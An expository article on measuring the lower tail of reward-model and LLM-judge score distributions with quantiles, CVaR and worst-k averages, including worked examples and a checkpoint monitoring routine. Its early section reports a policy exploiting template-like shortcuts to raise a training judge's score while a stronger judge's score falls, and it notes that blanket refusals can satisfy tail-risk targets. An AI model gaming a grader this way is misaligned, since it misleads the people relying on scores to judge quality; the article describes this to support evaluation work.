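# Tail risk measures for reward and judge-score distributions

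## Score distributions and three measures of their lower tail

A tail risk measure is a statistic that describes the worst part of a distribution. The best-known ones come from finance, where banks use them to measure rare but large losses. AI researchers have applied them to the scores that an automatic grader gives to a model's outputs. A chatbot can earn a high average score while one answer in a thousand contains dangerous medical advice, and the average will hardly change if the rate rises to two or three in a thousand.

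Most automatic graders are either reward models or judges. A reward model is trained to predict human preferences. Usually, as in *RewardBench 2* (2025), each training example is a prompt with two completions, one marked as better, and the reward model learns to output a single number that predicts which completion is preferred. A judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs, for example from 1 to 10 or against a checklist. Both give each output one number, its score, and a higher score is better.

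In reinforcement learning, the score is also the reward, and training changes the model, called the policy, to earn more of it. A rising score alone is therefore weak evidence of improvement, because the policy may have found answers that score well without being any better. Teams can check for this by regularly scoring a batch of outputs with another judge, usually stronger and more expensive, that isn't used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it every 20 steps on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. They graded the answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much. Both scores rose until about step 240. After that, the stronger judge's score fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

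The comparison works because the stronger judge stays the same throughout. If it is simply too harsh, its curve is too low by a constant amount, which cannot make the curve fall while the other one rises. Yang and colleagues concede that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could still produce this pattern. They checked which criteria the two judges disagreed on and how the outputs had changed, and both pointed to template-like shortcuts in the answers.

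The rating scale has to stay fixed along with the judge. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded the same responses on thirteen numerical scales. With all scores converted to 0–100, switching from the five-point scale to a 0-to-10 scale lowered the average score by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but raised it by 0.3 points on a set of mathematics problems.

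Each curve in these studies averages a set of scores. The measures below use only the lowest scores in the same set, so they require no extra judging.

### The low quantile, CVaR and the worst-k average

X is the score of an output drawn at random. The tail level α is the fraction of outputs in the tail under study, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. An evaluation batch is the set of n outputs that the judge scores at one checkpoint.

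The low quantile, which finance calls value-at-risk or VaR, is the score below which a fraction α of outputs falls. Precisely:

q(α) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

In a batch of n scores sorted from lowest to highest, the α-quantile is the score at position nα, rounded up if nα is not a whole number.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average score among the worst fraction α of outputs. It also goes by the names expected shortfall and tail value-at-risk. If scores never tie, it is the average of all scores at or below the quantile. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that holds with or without ties. Slightly rearranged, it is:

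CVaR(α) = (1/α) × { E[X; X < q] + q × (α − P(X < q)) }

Here q is short for q(α), and E[X; X < q] is the expected value of X with every score of q or more counted as zero. The second term adds scores exactly equal to q until the tail has probability α.

The worst-k average is the mean of the k lowest scores in a batch. With the scores sorted so that x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ,

W(k) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / k

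and with k = 1 it is the minimum.

*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) explains the difference between VaR and CVaR by the question each one answers. VaR answers "what is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases?", which Acerbi and Tasche consider a strange thing for a risk manager to ask. CVaR answers "what is the expected loss in the worst 5% of cases?" In a batch of 1,000 scores, the 5% quantile is the highest of the fifty lowest scores, and the 5% CVaR is the average of those fifty.

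The mean, the low quantile and CVaR are all weighted averages of quantiles. The mean weights every quantile from 0 to 1 equally, the low quantile puts all the weight on a single point, and CVaR spreads the weight evenly between 0 and α. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this family of measures to control the toxicity of model outputs.

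### A batch of 1,000 responses

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 responses on a 1-to-10 scale. Two of them score 1, eighteen score 4, eighty score 6 and nine hundred score 8.

The mean is 7.754. The fiftieth-lowest score is a 6, so the 5% quantile is 6. The 5% CVaR is the average of the lowest fifty scores, which are the two ones, the eighteen fours and thirty of the sixes. They add up to 2 + 72 + 180 = 254, so the 5% CVaR is 254 / 50 = 5.08. The 1% CVaR averages only the lowest ten scores, which are two ones and eight fours, giving 34 / 10 = 3.4. The worst-5 average is 14 / 5 = 2.8.

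Now suppose the policy gets slightly worse, and eight of the responses that scored 4 drop to 1, leaving ten responses at each score. If a score of 1 marks a severe outcome, meaning an answer bad enough to matter on its own, severe outcomes have become five times as common.

| | Original batch | Ten ones, ten fours | Same, with 24 eights raised to nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.754 | 7.730 | 7.754 |
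| 5% quantile | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% CVaR | 5.08 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 1% CVaR | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Worst-5 average | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The mean falls by 0.024, or about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, which is a small fraction of the 4.1 points that changing the rating scale alone produced on Arena-Hard. The 5% quantile doesn't change because the fiftieth-lowest score is still 6. The 5% CVaR falls by 0.48, twenty times as much as the mean, because it averages the same 24-point loss over 50 responses instead of 1,000. The 1% CVaR falls to 1.0.

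The last column shows how easily the mean recovers. Eight responses lost three points each, or 24 points in total, and raising 24 good answers from 8 to 9 offsets that loss. This improvement returns the mean to exactly 7.754 but does not change the tail measures, because those 24 answers were never in the tail.

The quantile has another fault. When a score is a sum of parts, as with a checklist, the quantile of the total can be lower than the sum of the parts' quantiles. Suppose a response earns one point for each of two criteria, and fails each of them 4% of the time, independently. The 5% quantile for each criterion is 1, since fewer than 5% of responses fail it. But 7.84% of responses fail at least one criterion, so the 5% quantile of the total is 1 out of 2. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the CVaR of a total score is never lower than the sum of the CVaRs of its parts, whatever the distribution.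 (They prove it for losses and call the property subadditivity.) In this example, each criterion has a 5% CVaR of 0.2, and the total has one of about 0.97, which is above the sum of 0.4. A team that monitors each criterion separately can therefore add up the CVaRs to get a floor for the CVaR of the total.

### Losses instead of scores

Finance papers work with losses, where high is bad, and so do several papers on language models. *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms in model outputs, reports the value-at-risk and CVaR of a risk score at level 0.95, and Chen and colleagues use a "disutility". Scores can be converted to losses, for instance by subtracting each score from 10. The lowest 5% of scores are then the highest 5% of losses, and the level changes from α = 0.05 to 1 − α = 0.95.

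In the original batch the losses are 9 (twice), 6 (eighteen times), 4 (eighty times) and 2 (nine hundred times). The 0.95 quantile of the losses is 4, and the average of the fifty largest is 246 / 50 = 4.92. Subtracting each of these from 10 gives back the score versions, 6 and 5.08.

It helps to check which convention a paper uses before copying its α level, because the lower-tail CVaR of scores at α = 0.95 is the average of everything except the top 5%. For the original batch, that average is 7.74, almost the mean.

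The quantile can be ambiguous even when the level is right. In the second batch, the lowest ten of the 1,000 responses, exactly 1%, all score 1, and the next score up is 4. The definition above gives a 1% quantile of 1. The standard definition for losses takes the smallest loss that at least 99% of outcomes do not exceed, which here is 6, equivalent to a score of 4. Both answers are valid, and a monitoring dashboard could show either. The 1% CVaR is 1.0 under both definitions. Acerbi and Tasche point out that in such a case the sample quantile keeps moving between the two ends of the gap, however large the sample. The average of the lowest scores does converge.

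### Tied scores at the cutoff

Judges tend to reuse the same few scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), ratings on a 1-to-10 scale bunched near the top. The answers that people preferred often scored above 8, and the ones they rejected scored only slightly lower. The amount of bunching depends on the judge. Histograms in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) show that two open-weight OpenAI models used most of a 1-to-10 scale, while Qwen3-235B scored nearly everything close to 10.

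The cutoff of the tail often falls inside a block of equal scores, as it does in the example. The worst 5% of the original batch is fifty responses. Twenty responses score below 6 and eighty score exactly 6, so CVaR counts the twenty and thirty of the eighty. It does not matter which thirty, since they all have the same score. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this as splitting the atom of probability at the cutoff. They show that CVaR is then a weighted average of the quantile and the mean of everything strictly worse. Here the twenty responses below 6 average 3.7 and make up two fifths of the tail, so CVaR is 0.4 × 3.7 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.08.

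Averaging every score at or below the quantile, as a shortcut for CVaR, can include too many responses when scores are tied. In the original batch, the shortcut averages all hundred responses that score 6 or less and gives 5.54. After the ten-and-ten change it gives 5.30, a fall of 0.24, which is half the fall in the true CVaR. The shortcut can also jump when the tail level changes slightly. At α = 0.02 the quantile is 4 and the shortcut gives 3.7. At α = 0.021 the quantile is 6, so the shortcut includes all eighty sixes and rises to 5.54, while CVaR rises from 3.70 to 3.81.

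Some recent work on language models nevertheless uses the shortcut as the definition of CVaR. *SHARP* defines CVaR as a plain conditional mean. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same, but then presents a formula that does split ties as equivalent. The difference hardly matters for reward models that output many decimals, because ties are rare. On an integer scale, the difference is as large as the example shows, and code that follows the printed definition will be wrong. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR correctly, by counting only as much of the block at the cutoff as needed to fill the tail.

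Using the probability-weighted mean of the scores a judge could give also removes most ties. A judge that writes "7" had some probability of writing "6" or "8" instead, so the mean has decimals. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such continuous scores work better than the single most likely integer, partly because the integers tie so often. Because this changes the scale, a team that wants to use these scores should start at the first checkpoint.

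Many ties at the maximum score can make CVaR redundant with the mean, and no choice of formula fixes this. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if the share of outcomes below the maximum is smaller than α, CVaR rises and falls with the mean. The tail then contains every imperfect outcome plus some perfect ones, so both statistics depend only on the total points lost, which CVaR divides by a smaller number. In the original batch, 10% of responses score below the top value of 8. At α = 0.2 the CVaR is 8 − 0.246 / 0.2 = 6.77, where 0.246 is the distance of the mean from 8. If a judge gives 97% of outputs a 10, a 5% CVaR adds no information to the mean, and α would have to be below 3% to do so.

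### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

CVaR has another expression that needs no sorting and no prior knowledge of the quantile. For scores it reads:

CVaR(α) = max over η of { η − E[(η − X)₊] / α }

The term (η − X)₊ equals η − X when that is positive and zero otherwise, so E[(η − X)₊] is the average shortfall below a threshold η. The CVaR is the highest value of the expression in braces over all values of η.

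For the original batch at α = 0.05, start with η = 6. The two ones fall short by 5 each and the eighteen fours by 2 each, 46 points in all, or 0.046 per response. Dividing by 0.05 gives 0.92, and 6 − 0.92 = 5.08. Other thresholds give less:

| Threshold η | Average shortfall | η − shortfall / 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.006 | 3.88 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 4.48 |
| 6 | 0.046 | 5.08 |
| 7 | 0.146 | 4.08 |
| 8 | 0.246 | 3.08 |

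Raising η by a small step increases the first term by that step. It also increases the shortfall by the same step for each response below η, so the penalty grows by the step times P(X < η) / α. At α = 0.05, the gain is larger as long as fewer than 5% of scores lie below η, and the penalty is larger once more than 5% do, so the expression peaks at the 5% quantile. If exactly a fraction α of scores lies below a gap, the expression is flat across the gap. For the second batch at α = 0.01, every η from 1 to 4 gives a CVaR of 1.0. This is the ambiguous quantile described earlier, and it doesn't affect the maximum.

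Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced the formula for financial losses, as a minimum instead of a maximum:

CVaR = min over ζ of { ζ + E[(L − ζ)₊] / (1 − β) }

with L the loss and β = 0.95. Setting L = −X and ζ = −η turns one version into the other, apart from the sign. The original proof assumed a continuous distribution, with no ties. In their later paper Rockafellar and Uryasev extended it to any distribution, provided that CVaR splits ties in the way described above. They note that no such formula exists for the plain conditional means.

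This appealed to finance because one can find the portfolio with the best CVaR by searching over portfolios and thresholds together, without recomputing the tail for each candidate. The same method works in training. Liu and colleagues use a small neural network to predict the threshold η for each prompt and tail level, and update it together with the policy.

### Worst-k averages and batch size

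The worst-k average is the easiest of the three measures to explain, and people can read the k outputs behind it. Its weakness is that k is a fixed count, so the fraction of outputs it covers changes with batch size. With k = 5, it covers the worst 1% of a batch of 500 but only the worst 0.1% of a batch of 5,000.

Take the policy behind the original batch, with 0.2% ones, 1.8% fours, 8% sixes and 90% eights, and suppose that batches of different sizes contain exactly those proportions. (Real batches will not, and for a statistic that rests on five outputs the luck of the draw is considerable.)

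| Batch size | Share covered by k = 5 | Worst-5 average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 |

The policy is the same in every row. A team that enlarged its evaluation set halfway through training would see the worst-5 average fall sharply, and might well mistake the drop for a change in the model.

Letting k grow in proportion to the batch size, k = αn, fixes this. The worst-k average is then the CVaR of the batch at level α, and Acerbi and Tasche prove that it converges to the CVaR of the underlying distribution as n grows. If αn is not a whole number, the last response gets a fractional weight. For example, 5% of 130 responses is 6.5, so the seventh-lowest score gets half weight.

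In a batch of 20 outputs or fewer, the 5% tail is at most one output, so the 5% CVaR equals the minimum score.

### Pooled and per-prompt tails

So far a batch has been a single list of scores, but most evaluation sets contain many prompts, often with several responses to each. The pooled tail consists of the worst scores across all prompts, while the per-prompt tail consists of the worst scores for each prompt separately. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is a different measure from the CVaR of the pooled scores.

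Suppose two prompts, A and B, have 100 responses each. For A, ten responses score 2 and ninety score 8. For B, five score 6 and ninety-five score 9. The worst five responses to A average 2 and the worst five to B average 6, so the average of the two per-prompt CVaRs at 5% is 4. The worst 5% of all 200 responses pooled together are the ten that score 2, all from prompt A, so the pooled CVaR is 2.

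Both calculations average ten responses. The per-prompt one has to take five from each prompt, while the pooled one takes the ten lowest scores overall, and no other set of ten can have a lower average. So the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the per-prompt CVaRs. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves this for any number of groups with any weights (for losses, so with the inequality reversed). The two are equal if all the prompts have the same cutoff score. For example, if B's five weak answers had also scored 2, both numbers would have been 2.

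*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an explicit formula for the relation. The pooled CVaR is the lowest value that any division of the tail among the groups can give. If A and B each supply half of the tail, the result is the per-prompt average, 4. If A supplies 80%, the result is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, and if A supplies all of it, the result is 2.

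Papers on language models differ in which version they use, often without comment. Chen and colleagues pool over prompts and responses. Liu and colleagues compute a CVaR for each prompt and average. *SHARP* computes one risk value per prompt and takes the worst 5% of prompts. In a per-prompt average over 1,000 prompts, a prompt with terrible answers contributes only a thousandth of the weight. In a pooled tail, a few hard prompts can fill the whole 5%, and answers to other prompts can get much worse before any of them enters it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that evaluations must cover both inputs and outputs, because a prompt that nearly always gets a safe answer may still get a harmful one often enough to matter at the scale of deployment. Sampling one response per prompt misses most failures of that kind. Even with 16 responses per prompt,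 the number that Yang and colleagues sample in training, a 5% per-prompt CVaR is just the score of the worst response.

For reward models there is a further difficulty with pooling. Most of them follow the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that response y beats response y′ to the same prompt is

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

with r the reward model's score. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference as it was, so training on such comparisons does nothing to make scores comparable between prompts. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it, the absolute value "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

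If the reward model in the two-prompt example scored every answer to prompt B five points lower, B's scores would be five ones and ninety-five fours. The pooled tail would then consist of B's five ones and five of A's twos. Half of it would come from B, which contributed nothing before, even though the ranking of answers within each prompt is unchanged. B's per-prompt CVaR would also be five points lower, but the shift would be the same at every checkpoint, so its changes over time would be unaffected. A judge that grades against a written scale should be less affected by this problem if it applies the scale evenly across subjects. With a reward model, we can subtract a reference value for each prompt before pooling, such as the starting policy's average score on that prompt. The pooled tail then holds the answers that fell furthest below their prompt's reference value, which may not be the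 answers with the lowest raw scores.

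## The case for monitoring the lower tail

In an average, a gain on one answer can cancel a loss on another. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a drug and is told to take a dangerous dose, and the judge's score for that answer falls from 8 to 1. If seven other people get travel tips that each score one point higher, the mean stays the same, but the better tips don't help the person who was given the dangerous dose. This happened in the 1,000-response batch above, where severe outcomes became five times as common and a few better answers brought the mean back to 7.754.

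The mean would be good enough if scores were proportional to real harm and benefit. An answer recommending a dangerous dose might then score −10,000, and the mean would drop sharply. But on a 1-to-10 scale, a fatal answer can score at most nine points below a perfect one. Reward models don't solve this because they capture the order of people's preferences but not their strength, as Chen and colleagues point out. A team could assign its own numbers to severe outcomes and average those, but then it has to decide how many dull answers are as bad as one fatal one. Choosing a tail level is also a value judgement, though probably an easier one to settle before the results come in.

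Heavy use makes the problem worse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that when people send models billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. A failure rate of one in a million produces a thousand failures per billion queries. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, someone who asks 20 questions a day, or 7,300 a year, has about a 52% chance of getting at least one harmful answer within the year. Doubling that rate would lower the average score on a 10-point scale by less than a thousandth of a point.

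Tail measures can't replace the mean, however, because a model that refuses every request can score well on them. Chen and colleagues note that a model can meet any risk target by declining to answer, and *SHARP* warns that a low measured risk may reflect refusals. If the judge marks down unhelpful answers, refusals will lower the mean, so a team needs both numbers.

### Rankings by average and by tail

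In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to rank language models by their tails. They compared twelve models on 5,000 examples from an instruction dataset and scored the answers with eight automatic metrics. They converted each score to a percentile among all the models' answers, then combined each answer's eight percentiles by taking their geometric mean.

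They then compared the models in pairs, using two standards from economics. One model has first-order dominance over another if its scores are at least as high at every quantile. It has second-order dominance if its CVaR is at least as high at every tail level, from the very worst answers up to α = 1, where CVaR is simply the mean. Any risk-averse person would prefer a model that dominates in the second sense. (Risk-averse here means that higher scores are better but each extra point is worth less than the one before.)

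Real models rarely dominate each other completely. For the second-order ranking, Nitsure and colleagues therefore squared the difference between two models' α × CVaR(α) at every α, then calculated the share of the total from levels where the supposedly better model was worse. A model's rank depends on the average of this share over its eleven opponents.

The most surprising result was that Flan-T5, an early instruction-following model from Google, ranked sixth by mean win rate but last by second-order dominance. Mean win rate is a common leaderboard statistic based on how often a model beats the others. It counts narrow and disastrous defeats equally, so a model can win a respectable number of comparisons and still have the worst failures of the group. Dominance rankings based on ChatGPT's grades also put Flan-T5 last or second to last.

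This is strong evidence against win rates but weaker evidence against averages. Flan-T5 had already fallen to eleventh under first-order dominance, which gives no extra weight to the tail, so most of its fall came from counting the size of each defeat, which an ordinary average also counts. In a second experiment, Nitsure and colleagues measured the toxicity of 200,000 completions from each of five models. The first-order and second-order rankings were the same on the full set of prompts.

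The mean minus the standard deviation is a popular summary, but it's a poor substitute for a tail measure because it penalises unusually good answers as much as unusually bad ones. In one comparison of identity attacks in completions of non-toxic prompts, it put Llama 2 7B ahead of MPT-30B, while second-order dominance and a summary based on CVaR both put MPT-30B first.

*SHARP* allows a more direct comparison of averages and tails. Eleven models answered 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three language models, two of which were also among the eleven, judged the answers without being shown which model wrote them. Their ratings gave each answer a harm level between 0 and 1 for each of bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The combined score is the sum of the logarithms of 1 minus each harm level. *SHARP* reverses the sign to get a risk, but the table below does not,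 so a harmless answer scores 0 and more harmful answers score lower.

| Model | Mean | 5% CVaR | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.16 | −1.69 | −2.00 to −1.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.45 | −3.78 | −4.25 to −3.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.46 | −3.50 | −3.83 to −3.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.21 | −5.29 | −5.61 to −4.95 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | −1.30 | −5.73 | −6.49 to −5.11 |
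| Llama 3.1 405B | −2.15 | −8.40 | −10.17 to −6.89 |

The paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the closest means of any pair, and their CVaRs differ by about 8%. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice as bad as another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as bad. The two models that the paper presents as a case where the mean and the tail lead to different decisions, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the 95% interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero.

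Across all eleven models, switching from the mean to CVaR reverses the order of one pair out of 55, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Removing either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge from the panel reverses three. On this evidence, the choice of judges affects the ranking more than the choice between mean and CVaR.

Rankings of different companies' models are probably a poor place to look for disagreement between the mean and the lower tail, because the models differ so much in overall quality that the worse ones tend to be worse across the whole score distribution. Two checkpoints from the same training run are much closer in quality, so the tail can more easily move one way while the mean moves the other. CVaR also takes almost no extra computation once the judge has scored the outputs.

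The tails in *SHARP* are more informative about which kind of harm to work on. All eleven models have a worse average for unreliable information than for bias, but nine have a worse CVaR for bias. On a scale where 1 is harmless, gpt-oss-120b averages 0.77 for reliability and 0.81 for bias, but its CVaRs are 0.22 and 0.18. A team that looked only at averages would work on reliability first. Part of this reversal may come from the scoring formula, which multiplies the bias level by up to 1.5 when the bias is explicit or intersectional but has no such multiplier for unreliable information.

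### Frequency and severity

A tail can get worse because bad outcomes become more common or more severe. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) presents a tool that reports on both. The user describes a behaviour, such as encouraging someone's delusions. One model invents scenarios meant to bring it out, another simulates the user and any software tools, and a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. Subtracting the rating from 11 gives a score where higher is better.

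Frequency, which Gupta and colleagues call the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts rated 7 or more (4 or less after the conversion). Bloom can report severity as the average rating and the full distribution of ratings. They used Bloom to test 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination of model and behaviour.

One validation test shows how an average can hide low scores. A model was instructed to display a quirk called contextual optimism. After the conversion, 60% of its transcripts scored 8 to 10 and 24% scored 2 to 4. The average must be between 6.1 and 8.1, and a model that behaved tolerably in every scenario could have the same average.

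The elicitation rate also has a limitation, because it would stay the same if every transcript that scored 4 dropped to 1. CVaR would fall, but it can't separate frequency from severity. For example, two batches of 1,000 responses would both have a 5% CVaR of 4 if the lowest fifty scores were twenty 1s and thirty 6s in the first batch and fifty 4s in the second. A count of severe outcomes next to the CVaR would distinguish them.

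### Quantile, CVaR or worst-k average

Chen and colleagues argue that quantiles often understate tail risk because they leave out everything more extreme. Quantiles also fail subadditivity, one of the four conditions for a coherent risk measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999). For scores, subadditivity means that the measure for a total must be no lower than the sum of the measures for its parts. The other three conditions are that raising some scores and lowering none must never lower the measure, adding a constant to every score must add the same constant to the measure, and multiplying every score by a positive number must multiply the measure by that number. CVaR meets all four conditions.

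The two-criterion checklist from earlier shows why this can lead to a bad decision. Both policies below fail each criterion 4% of the time, but the first policy's failures are independent, while the second policy fails both criteria whenever it fails either one.

| | Independent failures | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that fail both criteria | 0.16% | 4% |
| Mean | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 5% quantile | 1 | 2 |
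| 5% CVaR | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The quantile ranks the second policy higher, even though that policy fails both criteria 25 times as often. Its failures occur in 4% of responses, just below the 5% cutoff, so the quantile does not capture them.

The same insensitivity is an advantage when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly gives one good answer in the original batch of 1,000 a 1 instead of an 8. The mean falls by 0.007 and the 5% quantile stays at 6, but the 5% CVaR falls by 0.10, the 1% CVaR by 0.30 and the worst-5 average by 0.60. A 1-to-10 scale limits the damage a single error can do. Many reward models have no lowest score, so one absurdly low value can dominate the tail.

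This kind of noise is easier to estimate for CVaR than for the quantile. Chen and colleagues show that the variance of CVaR can be estimated from the batch by replacing every score above the quantile with the quantile, taking the ordinary variance, and adjusting for the tail level. The variance of the quantile depends on how densely the scores are packed around it, which is harder to estimate, so they resample the data instead.

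Another objection to CVaR concerns checking predictions. Suppose two teams predict the tail of next month's scores and want to know who was closer. If they predict the 5% quantile, each score below the prediction adds 0.95 per point of distance to the penalty, and each score above it adds 0.05 per point. Over many scores, the true quantile has the lowest average penalty. Statisticians call a measure with such a penalty elicitable, and Gneiting showed in 2011 that CVaR on its own is not elicitable.

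No penalty function guarantees that predicting the CVaR gives the lowest average penalty, as a small example shows. Model F always scores 4. Model G scores 1 on 2.5% of its answers and 7 on the rest. Both have a 5% CVaR of 4, so if such a penalty existed, 4 would be the best prediction for both. It would then also be the best prediction for a half-and-half mixture of their answers, because the average penalty on the mixture is the average of the penalties for F and G. But the mixture contains 1.25% ones and 50% fours, so its 5% CVaR is (1.25 × 1 + 3.75 × 4) / 5 = 3.25, not 4.

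Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that the problem goes away if the teams predict the quantile and CVaR together. When all scores are positive, one penalty that works is

e²/2 − e × { q − (q − x)₊ / α }

where q is the predicted quantile, e is the predicted CVaR (also positive) and x is the score that came in. The part in braces is the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression. For the original batch, the correct pair of 6 and 5.08 gives an average penalty of −12.90. Someone who predicted 6 for both would get −12.48, which is worse.

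This objection matters little for monitoring, where the team computes CVaR from scores it already has. It matters more for anyone who forecasts the tail from other data or trains a model to predict it. They can answer the objection by reporting the quantile along with CVaR.

The worst-k average, like a quantile or CVaR computed directly from a batch, requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Its main attraction is that a reviewer can read the k outputs. Reading transcripts helped Gupta and colleagues explain a puzzling result. They gave models ten quirks and checked whether Bloom could tell each modified model from an unmodified one. It succeeded with nine quirks but found no clear difference for self-promotion. They read the transcripts and found that the unmodified model promoted itself about as much as the modified one.

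CVaR is the best main tail statistic because it reflects how severe failures are and covers a fixed share of outputs. The quantile and the severe-outcome count help interpret it. Whatever the statistics show, the lowest-scoring outputs are worth saving to read.

### What to compute at each checkpoint

A monitoring routine based on these arguments could work as follows.

1. Before training starts, fix the prompts, the number of responses to each, the sampling settings and the judge, including its instructions and rating scale.
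2. Score a batch from a reference checkpoint, such as the starting policy or the version now in use. Use it to choose the tail level and the threshold for a severe outcome, and then leave both alone.
3. At each later checkpoint, generate new responses to the same prompts and score them. Record the mean, the quantile, CVaR and the number of severe outcomes.
4. Calculate the change in each statistic since the reference checkpoint, with an interval that takes account of the shared prompts.
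5. Save the k lowest-scoring outputs, along with the reference checkpoint's responses to the same prompts, and have someone read them.

Bloom illustrates why everything in the first step has to stay fixed. By default it generates new scenarios on every run, even from the same configuration, although users can set it to repeat exact prompts in single-turn tests. The results also depend on which model plays the user. For one quirk, a tendency to become increasingly peppy, the measured gap between the modified and unmodified models was about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six when other models did.

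In the second step, the tail level has to be smaller than the share of outputs that score below the maximum, or CVaR will only repeat the mean. Bourigault and colleagues similarly use a pilot batch to find out whether a tail-specific sampling plan is worthwhile. The exact level may not matter much, since in *SHARP*, moving from the worst 5% of prompts to the worst 10% or 2.5% reversed the order of only one of 55 pairs of models. Choosing the level in advance still stops a team from trying several and reporting the most flattering one.

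The fourth step can use the paired bootstrap from *SHARP*. For a set of 901 prompts, the bootstrap draws 901 prompts at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates CVaR for both checkpoints on the same draw and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, the change is probably not just due to which prompts were in the set. *SHARP* separated 44 of its 55 pairs of models this way. A team that tests every checkpoint will get false alarms more often than a single 95% interval suggests.

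Using the same prompts at each checkpoint matters because prompts vary widely in difficulty. In *SHARP*, the prompt accounted for 25.8% of the variation in scores and the model for 13.9%. If the prompts changed between checkpoints, a harder set could make the policy look worse. Pairing scores by prompt reduces noise most when the same prompts fill the tail at both checkpoints. If the policy starts to fail on prompts it used to handle well, the two tails overlap less and pairing helps less.

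The saved outputs help tell these situations apart. A prompt that scored 1 at both checkpoints points to an old weakness, while one that went from 8 to 1 points to either a new failure or a mistake by the judge. A reviewer can often tell which by reading the two responses side by side.

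## The case that an ordinary batch cannot measure the tail

A sceptic can agree that the worst outputs matter most and still object, mostly on arithmetic grounds, that an evaluation batch contains too few of them to measure the tail.

### How many severe outcomes a batch contains

In 0.2% of cases, the policy behind the original batch gives an answer that scores 1. Suppose a team scores 500 of the policy's responses. If the responses are independent, the number of severe outcomes follows a binomial distribution with an average of 500 × 0.002 = 1. The chance of seeing none is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 37%. The table gives the chance of each count at the current rate, double that rate and five times that rate.

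| Severe outcomes in 500 | Rate 0.2% | Rate 0.4% | Rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 27.1% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 27.1% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18.1% | 14.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14.3% | 73.6% |

An alarm set at three or more would fire in 8% of batches from an unchanged policy, so a team that wants fewer than 5% false alarms has to set the threshold at four. That alarm fires falsely in about 2% of batches, but it detects a doubled rate only 14% of the time and misses even a fivefold increase about a quarter of the time.

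Larger batches do better, though slowly. For each size below, the alarm is the lowest count that keeps false alarms under 5%.

| Batch size | Expected severe outcomes | Alarm at | False alarms | Doubled rate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 11 | 4% | 65% |
| 4,500 | 9 | 15 | 4% | 79% |

Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change they care about. Here that takes about nine expected severe outcomes, or roughly 4,500 responses. Power depends on the expected count rather than the batch size itself, so at a baseline rate of 0.02%, the same test would take 45,000 responses.

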